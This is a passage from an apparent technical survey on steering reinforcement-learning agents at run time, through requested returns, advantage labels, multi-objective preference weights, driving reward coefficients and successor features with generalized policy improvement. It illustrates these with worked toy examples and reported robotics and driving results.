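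Changing the requested score moved the agent's behavior in the right direction, which is easier than hitting a particular score. In a small maze, for example, requests for 10, 40 and 80 produced scores of 38, 47 and 80. The order was right, but the score for the lowest request was 28 points too high.

### When a high score was luck

Suppose an agent chooses once between a safe action, which always scores 5, and a gamble, which scores 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1. Both actions appear equally often in the data.

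Every recorded score of 10 or 0 came from the gamble, so a network that predicts actions from scores learns to gamble when the target is either number. An operator who requests the highest score, 10, therefore gets 1 on average, the same as one who requests the lowest, 0, while one who requests 5 gets 5. More data or a larger network would not help, because the network has correctly learned which action goes with which score.

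Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) gave a general condition for avoiding this. The agent achieves the requested result on average if the label used in training contains no information about chance events beyond what can be inferred from the agent's situation and actions. A score of 10 violates the condition because it can be used to infer that the gamble succeeded.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) derive an upper bound on how far an agent can fall short of its target. The bound is small when the environment is nearly deterministic and the requested score is common in the data, and it grows as outcomes become more random or the score rarer. Yang and Zhang restate a version for finite data. This version grows with the square of the episode's length and shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving it would take 16 times as much data.

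Several remedies replace the raw score with a label that excludes luck. Paster and colleagues' method, ESPER, sorts episodes into groups that reveal as little as possible about chance events, then labels each episode with its group's average score. In the example, every gamble would get the label 1 and every safe choice the label 5, so asking for the highest label in the data would lead the agent to choose the safe action. Dichotomy of Control learns a description of each episode that leaves out how the environment happened to respond. Villaflor and colleagues use separate transformers for the agent's choices and the environment's responses.

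Randomness doesn't always hurt performance this much. Wang and colleagues tested the decision transformer on the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random and the agent earns a reward for building a 128 tile. The agent succeeded 93 percent of the time. In the gamble, by contrast, one random event decides the entire score.

### Joining the good parts of different episodes

Like the goal-trained agents in the previous section, an agent trained on scores has trouble combining a good start from one episode with a good finish from another. *Free from Bellman Completeness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a two-step example.

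At each of two steps, the agent can take action A, which gives a reward of 1, or action B, which gives 0. The best plan is to take A twice, for a total of 2. The data contain two episodes, A then B and B then A, and both total 1. Both actions therefore appear in the data at every step, but no episode scored 2.

At the first step, the network was trained only on the target 1, once with A and once with B, so a request for 2 is unfamiliar. If it handles that request by mixing what it learned from those episodes, it will sometimes start with B and lose a point. Q-learning avoids this because it calculates that A is worth 1 at the last step, so A is worth 2 at the first step and B only 1.

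The argument depends on how a network responds to a target it hasn't seen, and a network could happen to guess right. Zhou and colleagues therefore give a second proof that doesn't depend on this, for policies that see only the current state and target. They construct two worlds with different rewards whose training data contain exactly the same combinations of state, return-to-go and action. In a two-step version, one world rewards action L at both steps, and the other rewards R at the first step and L at the second. The right first action is L in one world and R in the other, but the data are identical because adding up the rewards removes the information about which step earned them. No learning method that uses only these data can therefore be right in both worlds.

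The effect also appears in practice. Zhou and colleagues built a maze where, in half the recordings, the agent took a long detour to the goal, and in the other half it followed the start of a shorter route but stopped early. The decision transformer averaged a return of 57.2, below the best recorded return of 71.8, and never learned to join parts of different recordings.

One remedy is to create the missing high-scoring episodes before training. One network learns how the world responds to actions, and another learns how the recorded agent behaved. Together they simulate many new episodes, and the software keeps those that score higher than anything in the data. A return-conditioned policy trained on these episodes averaged 91.5 in the maze. On three simulated robot-arm tasks it succeeded 48, 51 and 68 percent of the time, compared with zero for the decision transformer. The gain over plain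 imitation was small on the third task, where imitation succeeded 61 percent of the time.

If the environment is random, keeping only the highest-scoring simulations could again select for lucky outcomes. Zhou and colleagues leave random environments as an open problem.

### Targets above anything in the data

People often give these agents a target higher than any recorded score, hoping for the best possible performance. This sometimes works. In the submarine game Seaquest, Chen and colleagues found that asking for more than the best recorded score led the agent to exceed that score. But the network was not trained on any examples with such a target, so an ordinary decision transformer may just as easily stay at its usual score or behave erratically.

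To test this, Pei and colleagues removed the best episodes from the Hopper and Walker2d data, then requested scores across the whole range, including some above the new maximum. The decision transformer often missed the requested score where few recordings remained, while Doctor stayed closer to it. When every proposed action is worth less than the target, Doctor picks the best one, because its value is closest to the target.

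Q-ALIGN DT should behave similarly. Yang and Zhang prove that as the target rises without limit, their policy moves toward the action with the highest Q-value, provided the data cover every action and the Q-values stay fixed. With both methods, asking for an impossibly high score amounts to asking the agent to do its best. An operator who sees a disappointing score still can't tell whether the target was impossible or the agent failed to follow it. Doctor's verifier could help, since it estimates the value of the available actions, but Pei and colleagues use those estimates only to choose actions.

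### Asking for better than expected

Another approach is to ask the agent for actions that are better than usual instead of a total score. The *advantage* of an action is its Q-value minus the average value of the state, so it is positive if the action is better than what the agent would normally do there. *ACT* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2023) labels every recorded action with its estimated advantage and trains a transformer to predict actions from these labels.

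This solves the gambling problem. The safe action is worth 5 and the gamble is worth 1, so an agent that chose both equally often would average 3. The safe action therefore has an advantage of +2, and the gamble has an advantage of −2. A lucky win doesn't change the gamble's label, because the Q-value averages over wins and losses. Q-values also let the method combine parts of different episodes. The labels can come from isolated steps, whereas a return-to-go requires a recording that runs to the end of the episode.

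The protection depends on how the software estimates the advantage. Gao and colleagues also use an estimate that relies partly on the rewards actually received, which works better when rewards are rare. At its extreme setting, this estimate is the recorded return minus the state's average value. A winning gamble then gets 10 − 3 = +7, the highest label in the data, so an agent asked for the highest advantage again chooses the gamble.

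Using advantage as the target also leaves the operator less to choose. In ACT, a separate network sets the target to its estimate of the highest advantage available in each state. The operator could enter a lower number by hand, but an advantage of +2 means "somewhat better than usual here", which is hard to translate into a final score.

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, used a simpler version in 2025 for π*0.6, a robot policy that follows written instructions. A value network estimates whether each recorded action was better or worse than expected, and the policy receives this estimate as a label during training. At run time the label is always set to "better". This lets the policy learn from failed attempts without copying them. The company uses the label to improve performance, while the written instruction still specifies the task.

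## Setting the weights of competing rewards

A preference-conditioned policy takes its objective as a set of weights on competing rewards. If a robot uses too much energy, an operator can raise the weight on saving energy, which neither a goal state nor a target return allows.

### Training one policy for many settings

De las Heras Molins and colleagues train their agents with MOPPO, which adapts the standard algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization) to handle several rewards. The software draws new weights for each episode, as usual, but the environment gives a separate reward for each aim, and the critic predicts each aim's return separately.

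The software uses these predictions to estimate the advantage of each action for each reward, then multiplies the advantages by the weights and adds them up. Suppose an action has an advantage of +2 for speed and −5 for energy. With weights of 0.8 on speed and 0.2 on energy, the sum is +0.6, so training makes the action more likely. With equal weights, the sum is −1.5, so training makes it less likely. The critic keeps its predictions for each reward separate, so it can learn how the agent's behavior affects energy use even in episodes where energy has almost no weight.

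Experience recorded under one set of weights can also be reused to train with others. In *Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Shianifar, Schukat and Mason (2025) copy recorded steps and attach new weights to the copies, much as hindsight relabeling attaches new goals. The separate rewards stay the same, so the software only has to recompute their weighted sum.

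### What a weighted sum cannot select

One outcome *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one. The *Pareto front* is the set of achievable outcomes that no other achievable outcome dominates. An agent on the front can gain on one reward only by giving up some of another.

Suppose a delivery robot can sprint, creep or trot. Sprinting earns 10 points for speed and 0 for saving energy, creeping earns 0 and 10, and trotting earns 4 and 4. None of these dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. But no choice of weights selects trotting. If the weights sum to 1, its weighted sum is always 4, while the better of sprinting and creeping always has a sum of at least 5. If trotting earned 6 and 6 instead, it would win whenever the weight on speed was between 0.4 and 0.6.

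On a graph of the two rewards, trotting at 4 and 4 lies below the straight line between sprinting and creeping. The front is *non-convex* there, so maximizing a weighted sum never selects trotting. As the operator moves the weight on speed past 0.5, the robot switches directly from creeping to sprinting. Alternating between the two would average 5 points on each reward over many trips, which beats trotting, but no single trip would be both reasonably fast and reasonably economical.

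Weights also can't enforce a strict order of priority. However small the weight on a minor aim, a large enough gain on it can outweigh a small loss on the main one.

### Why common scores miss an ignored input

An agent that ignores its weights can get a perfect expected utility score, as the three-state world showed. The other common score, *hypervolume*, has the same weakness. It measures the size of the region of outcomes that an agent's results dominate, bounded below by a chosen reference point. With two rewards, this size is an area. Suppose an agent earns 3 and 1 when the operator favors the first reward, and 1 and 3 when the operator favors the second. Measured from zero, the area is 5. An agent that swaps these two results, doing the reverse of what the operator wants, also gets 5, and one that earns 3 and 3 at every setting gets 9.

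De las Heras Molins and colleagues tested this in Tetris, Snake and a MOBA, a type of game in which two teams fight over a map. They compared MOPPO with two agents that never receive the weights: ordinary PPO, trained on a single reward, and MOPPO without the weight input. They trained 30 agents of each kind for each game and evaluated the best ones, testing MOPPO at 30 evenly spaced weight settings.

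In the MOBA, ordinary PPO had a hypervolume of 1.33, compared with 0.37 for MOPPO, and a higher expected utility. It also had the higher scores on both measures in Snake. PPO was often the stronger player, and stronger play raises both scores whether or not the operator has any control. MOPPO, which could respond to its reward weights, scored higher on both measures only in Tetris.

The researchers propose using a rank correlation instead. For each reward, the evaluator ranks the settings by the weight on that reward and by the return the agent earned on it, then compares the two rankings with Spearman's coefficient. A value of 1 means that more weight always brought more of the reward, 0 means no tendency either way, and −1 means that more weight always brought less.

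| Game | Rank correlation for each reward |
|---|---|
| Tetris | combos 0.874, dropping pieces 0.733, rotating pieces 0.695 |
| Snake | food −0.160, corpses −0.655, death 0.959 |
| MOBA | death 0.520, experience 0.737, towers 0.056 |

The values for food in Snake and towers in the MOBA were not statistically significant. The Snake operator could therefore control how much the agent avoided dying, but had no reliable control over food, and putting more weight on corpses tended to have the opposite of the intended effect. The three Snake values average about 0.05, which hides both the control over dying and the reversed effect for corpses.

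The agent had evidently not learned to maximize the weighted sum at every setting. If it had, raising one reward's weight while the other two weights kept their ratio could never have reduced the return on that reward, so a trade-off between the rewards can't explain the −0.655. De las Heras Molins and colleagues suspect a flaw in the reward design.

Rank correlation measures only order, so an agent whose energy use changed by a tenth of a percent across the whole range of weights could still score 1. With three rewards, even a perfect agent may score below 1, because its return on one reward also depends on how the remaining weight is split between the other two.

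Many papers still report only the older scores. Shianifar and colleagues used relabeled experience to raise expected utility on a simulated humanoid from 323 to 1,613, and hypervolume rose on five of six simulated bodies. Their agent learned a better range of behaviors, but they didn't measure whether an operator's weights select the right behavior from that range.

### Three weights on a robot dog

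Mousa and colleagues did measure this. Their reward for the Unitree Go2 has eleven terms, and they grouped eight of them into the operator's three aims of tracking, stability and efficiency. The other three terms encourage the robot to take long enough steps, use all four feet evenly and keep its joints near a normal posture. They count in full whatever weights the operator chooses.

The researchers compared this design with three alternatives in simulation.

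| Treatment of the three walking terms | Mean rank correlation | Falls | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always count in full | 0.741 | 6.0% | 0.693 |
| Left out | 0.638 | 13.1% | 0.906 |
| Part of the operator's three aims | 0.699 | 16.5% | 0.626 |
| A fourth aim with its own weight | 0.447 | 21.8% | 0.512 |

Giving the operator a fourth weight made the robot harder to control and much more likely to fall. Someone choosing by hypervolume would have picked the version without walking terms, which fell more than twice as often as the chosen design.

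Mousa and colleagues also added a small training bonus for choosing different actions under different weights, to discourage the network from ignoring them. It isn't clear that this made the robot easier to control. The mean correlation was 0.80 without the bonus, 0.79 at the strength they chose and 0.48 at ten times that strength. The bonus rewards different actions even when they don't suit the weights. At the chosen strength, though, the fall rate dropped from 9.8 to 8.3 percent.

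In the largest test, the researchers drew 100 random weight settings and ran 1,024 simulated robots at each, with disturbances. The mean correlation was 0.843 overall, with 0.775 for tracking, 0.829 for stability and 0.927 for efficiency. The test included weights below 0.1, which training never used, and about half of all possible settings lie outside the training range. The robots fell in 7.5 percent of runs, mostly near the extremes. Putting all the weight on one aim probably raises the risk of a fall.

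This flexibility reduced performance only slightly. Compared with separate policies trained for each setting, the single policy did better on tracking and efficiency when the operator asked for them, but worse on stability. It fell in 8.4 percent of runs, compared with 12.6 percent for the separate policies.

On the real robot, the researchers raised one weight at a time to 0.8 and compared the results with those from equal weights. The robot followed the same recorded commands at every setting in one condition, and a person steered it with a joystick in the other two. The table shows the change in the average of five runs.

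| Aim with weight 0.8 | Measure | Recorded commands | Fast, joystick | Slow, joystick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Energy per metre | −17.9% | −30.4% | −11.3% |
| Tracking | Position error | −24.2% | −25.5% | −38.7% |
| Stability | Largest body tilt | −19.4% | −59.0% | −8.7% |

All nine changes went in the intended direction. The main figures the paper reports, 30.4, 38.7 and 59.0 percent, are the best of the three conditions for each aim. All three come from joystick runs, where differences in steering may have contributed. The runs with recorded commands allow a fairer comparison, and they showed improvements of between 18 and 24 percent.

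Whether the tracking setting helped also depends on which error is measured. In training, the tracking reward depends on how closely the robot matches its commanded speed and turning rate, not on its position. On hardware, the tracking setting reduced position error but increased speed error in all three conditions, by 11, 72 and 32 percent. Mousa and colleagues suggest that the robot made more aggressive corrections, which kept it from drifting off course.

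### Earlier controllers with adjustable weights

In March 2026, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PCHC*, demonstrated a policy with adjustable weights for aims an operator would understand on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. The operator could trade stride length against resistance to pushes while the robot walked, or energy use against resistance to pushes while it got up from the floor. As in the work of Mousa and colleagues, the operator could not adjust the remaining rewards. Mousa and colleagues describe their work as, to their knowledge, the first demonstration of such a policy on a real robot, but *PCHC* preceded it.

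The idea of adjustable weights for moving bodies is older still. In 2025, Alegre and colleagues published AMOR, a preference-conditioned controller that makes characters follow reference motions. Li and colleagues describe their hardware trials without giving figures, so Mousa and colleagues' contribution to the humanoid work is measurement.

The policy in PCHC contains five small networks, each assigned a position on the scale between the two aims. A fixed formula based on the Beta distribution uses the operator's weights to blend the five outputs. Changing the weights therefore always changes the blend, whereas an ordinary network that receives the weights as an extra input can learn to ignore them. However, the formula handles only two aims.

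In simulation, Li and colleagues tested five settings with 1,000 robots each. As they shifted weight from saving energy to resisting pushes, average energy use in the get-up task rose with each setting, from 463 to 666 joules, and so did the share of robots that stayed standing after a strong push, from 62 to 97 percent. In the walking task, average stride length ranged from 0.42 to 0.79 metres, and the longest strides came with the largest deviations from the robot's path.

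### Changing the weights during a run

An agent that lets an operator choose weights before a run may not handle a change halfway through. The training methods above typically hold the weights fixed for a whole episode, so a switch can put the agent in a situation it has rarely met, such as running at full speed when the new weights reward slow movement. A policy with memory may also carry over information from the old setting. Mousa and colleagues kept the weights fixed throughout every run, both in simulation and on hardware, so they did not test live switching.

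De las Heras Molins and colleagues tried changing the reward weights during one episode of Tetris, about a minute long. For the first 500 steps, they split the weight equally between combos and dropping pieces quickly. Then they moved all the weight to rotating pieces. After a short delay, which they attribute to the network's memory, the agent rotated pieces much more often. They judged this by watching the episode, so the test shows that switching can work but not how reliably.

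Li and colleagues reversed their two weights at once, from one extreme to the other, while a simulated humanoid was moving, and the humanoid changed its behavior without falling. They don't report how many times they tried this.

The best evidence from hardware comes from *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, in which a robot dog carries loose boxes. Like AMOR, the system uses a second network to set the weights. The researchers first trained a policy that accepts any balance between moving and protecting the boxes, then froze it and trained the second network to choose a new balance every 0.08 seconds. This network uses only the robot's motion and joint sensors, so it can't observe the boxes directly. A training penalty discourages sudden changes to the weights.

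In one run over a steep slope, the weight on the reward for the boxes was about 0.95 while the robot stood still, between 0.5 and 0.7 as it set off on flat ground, 0.8 on the way up and 0.9 on the way down. Across 80 hardware trials on slopes and steps, with two or three boxes, the robot succeeded 85 percent of the time, compared with 67.5 percent for a policy trained with one fixed reward. Weights can therefore change many times in a run on a real robot, at least when they change gradually.

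The improvement may not come mainly from constant adjustment. In simulation, the researchers also identified, after the tests, the best unchanging setting for each combination of terrain and load. These settings succeeded 73.8 percent of the time, compared with 69.9 percent for the self-adjusting robot and about 67 percent for the fixed-reward policy. The second network seems useful mostly because it finds a reasonable setting without a search.

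It also takes the choice away from the operator. The second network has its own fixed reward for following speed commands and keeping the boxes in place. An operator who wanted to give the boxes more weight than this reward gives them would have to override the network or retrain it.

Setting the weights by hand had a different problem. When the weight on the boxes fell below 0.4, the robot dropped them so often that it scored worse on both aims, even though movement now had more weight. This happened because a dropped box ended the test run. In training, the episode continued after a drop, so a policy with little weight on the boxes could keep earning rewards for moving.

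### Reward coefficients in simulated driving

Some driving policies take a longer list of weights. GIGAFLOW, a 2025 system, uses *self-play*, in which one policy controls many cars in the same simulation and learns from their encounters. Each car has its own random coefficients for rewards such as avoiding collisions and staying in lane, and the policy receives them as input. These coefficients work like preference weights, except that they don't have to add up to one. Their main purpose is to fill the simulation with varied drivers so that the policy learns to cope with all of them.

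Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained similar policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and checked what the coefficients changed. Cars with a low penalty for collisions crashed more. In 49 percent of collisions, at least one of the two cars had a collision coefficient below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 19 percent expected if cars were paired at random.

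The coefficient on the penalty for leaving the road had an effect only in the bottom quarter of its range. Above 0.25, cars left the road equally often whatever its value. An input that set how far from the center of the lane the car should drive worked much more evenly. Most cars stayed close to the requested offset, up to 30 centimetres to either side.

A high coefficient can't make up for a badly defined reward. Sisask and colleagues set every reward coefficient to its maximum for their tests in the driving simulator CARLA, then inspected 110 red-light violations by one policy. Most arose because CARLA and the training simulator apply different rules to cars that have already crossed the stop line. But in about 16 percent, the car went around the stop line through the oncoming lane. The penalty applies only to crossing the line, which covers only the car's own lane, so raising the coefficient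 further would make this detour more attractive.

Other rules, such as yielding to pedestrians, had no coefficient that an operator could have raised. The car stopped in 39 percent of 64 test scenes in which a pedestrian was waiting at a crosswalk.

Researchers can also use the coefficients to create traffic for testing other drivers. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš et al., 2026) produced aggressive, normal and cautious traffic from one network by changing ten coefficients. The type of traffic clearly affected how the tested drivers performed. On difficult scenes, for example, one self-play policy scored 58 out of 100 in aggressive traffic and 44 in cautious traffic.

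Developers tend to choose one fixed setting of the coefficients for the car they deploy. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis et al., 2026) randomized twelve coefficients in training, then fixed them all to a single "careful-driver" setting. *CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu et al., 2026) also uses one fixed setting at deployment, but first varies the coefficients to repair the policy. Most of the policy's failures were timeouts, in which the car kept yielding or got stuck. The software returns to an earlier moment in a failed drive and retries it with coefficients for five styles, from cautious to aggressive, without changing the network. It discards any retry that causes a new or earlier accident for another car. It then trains the policy to reproduce the successful retries under its normal setting, so that the car can be more assertive where necessary without a change in coefficients.

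## Successor features: valuing known behaviors under a new reward

A preference-conditioned policy has to train on many weight settings before an operator can use them. An agent with successor features instead stores a prediction of what each behavior it already knows will lead to. When the operator changes the reward, the software recalculates the value of those predicted outcomes.

### Separating what happens from what it is worth

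*Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (Dayan, 1993) proposed describing a state by the states that follow it, so that an agent treats two states as similar if they lead to similar futures. This description, the *successor representation*, lists the discounted number of future visits to every state under a given policy. Multiplying each state's number by its reward and summing the results gives the return.

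A robot has far too many states for such a list. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the states with a short list of features, such as whether the agent has just picked up a certain kind of object. They assume that the reward for a step from s to s′ is a weighted sum of these features, r = φ(s, a, s′)·w. Here φ is the list of features, w is the list of weights, and the dot stands for the weighted sum. If φ₁, φ₂ and so on are the features at successive steps, the Q-value is

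Q(s, a) = E[φ₁·w + γφ₂·w + γ²φ₃·w + …] = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …]·w = ψ(s, a)·w

where E is the average over chance events. The weights come out of the sum because they stay the same throughout. What remains, ψ, is the list of *successor features*. It depends on the policy and on how the world responds, but not on the reward, so a new reward needs only new weights. The operator can write these directly, or score some example steps and let the software find the weights that best fit the scores.

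In the three-state world, let the two features be "in s1" and "in s2", and suppose the agent knows one policy, which is to go to s1. After a1, it spends every step in s1, so the successor features are (10, 0). After a0, it reaches s1 one step later, which gives (9, 0). After a2, it can't leave s2, which gives (0, 10).

With weights of (1, 0), the Q-values of a0, a1 and a2 are 9, 10 and 0, so the agent takes a1. If the operator changes the weights to (0, 1), the values become 0, 0 and 10, and the agent takes a2 without any further learning. The value of 0 for a0 is too low, because the calculation assumes the agent will return to its old policy after the first action. This error does no harm here, but it can in other environments.

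### Combining several known policies

An agent that knows several policies can evaluate all of them under the new reward. In *generalized policy improvement* (GPI), it takes the action with the highest value under any of them:

π(s) = argmaxₐ maxᵢ ψᵢ(s, a)·w

Suppose the agent in the three-state world also knows a policy that heads for s2, and the operator sets both weights to −1, making s1 and s2 both bad. Either policy alone would lose 10. Under either policy, a0 is worth −9 and the other actions −10, so the agent takes a0. This returns it to s0, where it repeats the calculation and takes a0 again. It therefore stays in s0 forever and loses nothing, although neither stored policy would do this.

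Barreto and colleagues prove that the combined policy is never worse than any of the stored policies if their values are exact. The argument starts with an agent that uses the GPI rule for a certain number of steps and then switches to whichever stored policy has the highest value. With zero steps, the agent just follows the best stored policy. Adding a step of the rule can't lower the return, because the agent can still choose the action that the stored policy would have taken. As the number of steps grows, the agent ends up using the rule all the time.

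If the estimated values are wrong by up to ε, the combined policy can fall short of the best stored one by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 20ε with a discount factor of 0.9. A second bound compares it with the best possible policy, whose value is Q*:

Q*(s, a) − Q^π(s, a) ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε)

Here φ_max is the greatest length of the feature vector, and minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ is the distance from the new weights to the nearest ones for which the agent knows an optimal policy. So the agent should do well on a reward similar to one for which it already has an optimal policy. But the bound is loose. For the switch from (1, 0) to (0, 1) with one stored policy, it allows a loss of about 28, even though the highest possible return is 10 and the agent loses nothing.

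### The first transfer experiments

In one of Barreto and colleagues' tests, an agent crossed four rooms to a goal, picking up or avoiding objects of three classes. The rewards for the classes changed every 20,000 steps, 250 times in all. The agent with successor features and GPI earned more than twice the average return of a method that reuses old policies in a simpler way. That method earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning. However, the agent also learned a new policy for each task, so the result is better evidence of faster learning than of run-time control.

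A second test is closer to what an operator would need. As a simulated two-joint arm trained to reach four targets, it also got better at reaching eight others. But the features were the distances to all twelve targets, so the designers had accounted for the test targets before training began.

In *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018) moved the object-collecting task to a 3D room that the agent saw through its own camera. They used the rewards of the training tasks as the features, which makes each successor feature an ordinary Q-value for one training task. When the rewards changed, the agent estimated the new weights from the rewards it received and performed well almost immediately. It often avoided objects with negative rewards, although it had seen only positive rewards in training.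 On some tasks, agents that kept learning eventually matched or outperformed it.

The agent has to compare every available action, which is easy in these experiments because there are few actions. In the four rooms, for example, it can only move up, down, left or right. A robot dog's joint targets vary continuously, so an agent controlling one would need another way to find the best action.

### One network for many policies

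GPI can miss a good plan if no stored policy would complete it. *Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a traveler who can go straight to the best café, whose coffee and food features are (1, 0), or to the best restaurant, whose features are (0, 1). Other places offer some of both, but finding them takes research, which carries a small penalty.

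Suppose the traveler wants both equally, with weights of (0.7, 0.7), and doing the research reduces the reward by 0.1. The café and the restaurant are each worth 0.7, while a place with features (0.7, 0.7) is worth about 1, or 0.9 after subtracting the 0.1. But under both stored policies, the traveler would still go to the café or the restaurant after the research. The research therefore gets a value of 0.6, less than the 0.7 for going directly, so the traveler never does it.

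*Universal successor features* address this by training one network to predict ψ(s, a, z) for many policies. The vector z selects the policy to evaluate by giving the weights for which it would be best, and w gives that policy's value under the current reward. As with relabeled preference weights, each recorded step can be reused for any weights, so the network can learn about policies the agent has never followed. In the traveler's world, this method soon came close to the best possible return after training on data from only the pure coffee and pure food tasks.

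For a new reward, the agent can set z equal to w and rely on the network to generalize, or it can apply GPI to the policies from training. In a 3D room like the earlier one, Borsa and colleagues found that GPI over four training policies worked better. Including the network's predictions for z equal to w in GPI sometimes made the agent worse, especially when some rewards were negative. They think this was probably because the predictions were less accurate for an unfamiliar z, and GPI can choose an action because its value is overestimated. When they trained the network on a wider range of z, setting z equal to w worked almost as well as GPI.

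### Which policies to store

The GPI guarantee helps little if all the stored policies are poor. Barreto and colleagues give an extreme case in which every training task penalizes the agent for picking up objects, so the best policy for each task is to stand still. The features can still express a reward for collecting objects, but the agent has no useful behavior to combine.

In *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer Using Generalized Policy Updates*, Alver and Precup (2021) tested several sets of policies in a grid with red and green items. A common choice is to train one policy to collect red items and another to collect green ones, each indifferent to the other color. Combinations of these two did badly when the reward favored one color and penalized the other. Two policies that each collected one color and avoided the other did well on all 17 test rewards.

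Alver and Precup prove that such a set of policies, one per feature, lets the agent earn the highest total reward for any weights. The proof assumes that the world has no randomness, that the agent can collect each feature separately, and that it doesn't matter how long the agent takes. The same kind of set performed poorly in a later test with discounting, where speed matters.

That test comes from Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer*. They show that choosing policies for successor features is the same problem as covering every setting of preference weights, and they adapt a method called optimistic linear support to solve it.

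For the delivery robot from the previous section, the software first trains a policy for each extreme setting, which gives sprinting and creeping. Sprinting becomes better than creeping when the weight on speed passes 0.5. A theorem from 1988 shows that the largest gap between the stored policies and the best possible one always occurs at a crossover like this, so the software trains there next. If trotting earns 6 on both objectives, it beats sprinting and creeping at this setting, and the software stores it. This creates new crossovers at 0.4 and 0.6, and the process continues until training at a crossover brings no improvement.

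The finished set contains an optimal policy for every setting of nonnegative weights that add up to one, so GPI is also optimal for those weights. To cover penalties, the designer would have to include features with their signs reversed.

In practice, GPI often needs only part of the set. In Deep Sea Treasure, a small grid game in which a submarine trades the value of treasure against time, GPI reproduced every policy in the full set from just three stored policies. With a simulated arm, five policies were enough, while 15 policies trained on randomly chosen tasks still did not perform as well.

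### Keeping the predictions accurate

All these methods rely on good predictions of the successor features. A network usually learns them from the relation

ψ(s, a) = E[φ + γψ(s′, π(s′))]

which means that the features an agent expects from now on are those of the next step plus the discounted features expected after it. Training reduces the mismatch between the two sides. The usual method, called semi-gradient learning, adjusts the prediction on the left while treating the right as fixed, even though both come from the same network. The target therefore moves after every adjustment, and learning can oscillate or diverge.

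Shrirao, Priyadarshi and Diddigi (2026), in *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, adjust both sides. They trained agents on several tasks in turn and then tested them on all of them. Compared with the usual method, average return rose from 0.41 to 3.38 in a four-room grid, from 38.7 to 71.7 with a simulated arm, and by 24 to 39 percent in three mazes. The mismatch was 5 to 46 times smaller, and each training step took about as long. These are averages of only three runs, but the new method had a higher average return in all five environments.

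Shrirao and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, training settles at a point where small adjustments no longer reduce the error, though the predictions may still be inaccurate. The proof covers only versions that pick tasks at random. These versions did better than the older methods but not as well as training on the tasks in order.

The full-gradient method is harder to use when the same action can lead to different states, because reducing the mismatch for one outcome at a time gives biased predictions. When the researchers replaced 20 or 30 percent of the agent's actions with random ones, averaging over five possible next states raised final returns by 17 to 31 percent. For the arm, they drew these states from the simulator, but a real robot can't return to exactly the same state five times to sample them.

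Even accurate predictions go out of date if the effects of actions change. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) points out that earlier work on transfer mostly changed the reward weights and kept those effects fixed. If a1 in the three-state world began to lead to s2, the stored prediction of (10, 0) would still send an agent rewarded for reaching s1 to the wrong state, and changing the weights would not correct the prediction.

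### Rewards that the features cannot express

Suppose the operator of the three-state world sets the reward per step to 1 in s0, 0.8 in s1 and 0 in s2. The best plan is to stay in s0, for a return of 10. But the features record only whether the agent is in s1 or s2. Both are 0 in s0, so the predicted reward there is 0 for any weights. The best-fitting weights, (0.8, 0), give the correct reward in s1 and s2 but not in s0.

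With these weights, a0, a1 and a2 are worth 7.2, 8 and 0, so the agent goes straight to s1 and collects 8. It works correctly, but it pursues the fitted reward, which differs from the one the operator supplied. More data wouldn't help, because no example of s0 can change the fit.

A walking robot could fail in the same way if its operator rewarded quiet steps but its features covered only speed and energy use. If fast steps tend to be loud, the best fit puts a negative weight on speed, so the robot slows down. But the fitted reward is the same for a soft step and a loud one at the same speed and energy use, so it doesn't steer the robot toward the soft one.

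Barreto and colleagues extend their guarantee to such rewards by adding a term for the largest error in the fit:

‖Q* − Q^π‖ ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (‖r − r_fit‖ + minⱼ ‖r_fit − rⱼ‖ + ε)

The vertical bars mean the largest difference anywhere, r is the true reward, r_fit is the fitted one, and rⱼ are the rewards for which the agent knows an optimal policy. This suggests that performance should decline gradually as the fit gets worse. They tested this in the 3D room with a set of training tasks that could not express different rewards for the third and fourth object types. Performance fell on some tasks that needed this distinction, but usually not by much.

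The size of the error doesn't determine how much the agent loses, however. In the three-state world, the largest error is 1, in s0, and the agent gets 8 instead of 10. If the reward in s1 were 0.01 instead of 0.8, the largest error would still be 1, but the agent would still go to s1 and get 0.1 instead of 10. An operator can at least compare the fitted rewards with the real ones before the agent acts. A large error is a good reason not to trust the agent with that reward, although a check on sampled states can miss errors elsewhere.

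Adding a feature for "in s0", which the designer had left out, solves the problem without training another policy. With the features in the order s0, s1, s2, the policy that heads for s1 has successor features of (1, 9, 0) for a0 and (0, 10, 0) for a1. Weights of (1, 0.8, 0) give a0 a value of 8.2 and a1 a value of 8. The agent takes a0, makes the same choice at every later step and collects the full 10, even though its only stored policy would leave s0 immediately.

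For some tasks, adding another feature of this kind isn't enough because the right weights depend on the current state. Alver and Precup asked their agent to collect all the items of one color before the other, and in another task to collect whichever color was more common. No fixed weights work for either task, so they trained a second policy to choose new weights at each step. It eventually performed as well as an agent trained directly on the task, but it had to learn each task first, so the operator could no longer change the objective immediately.

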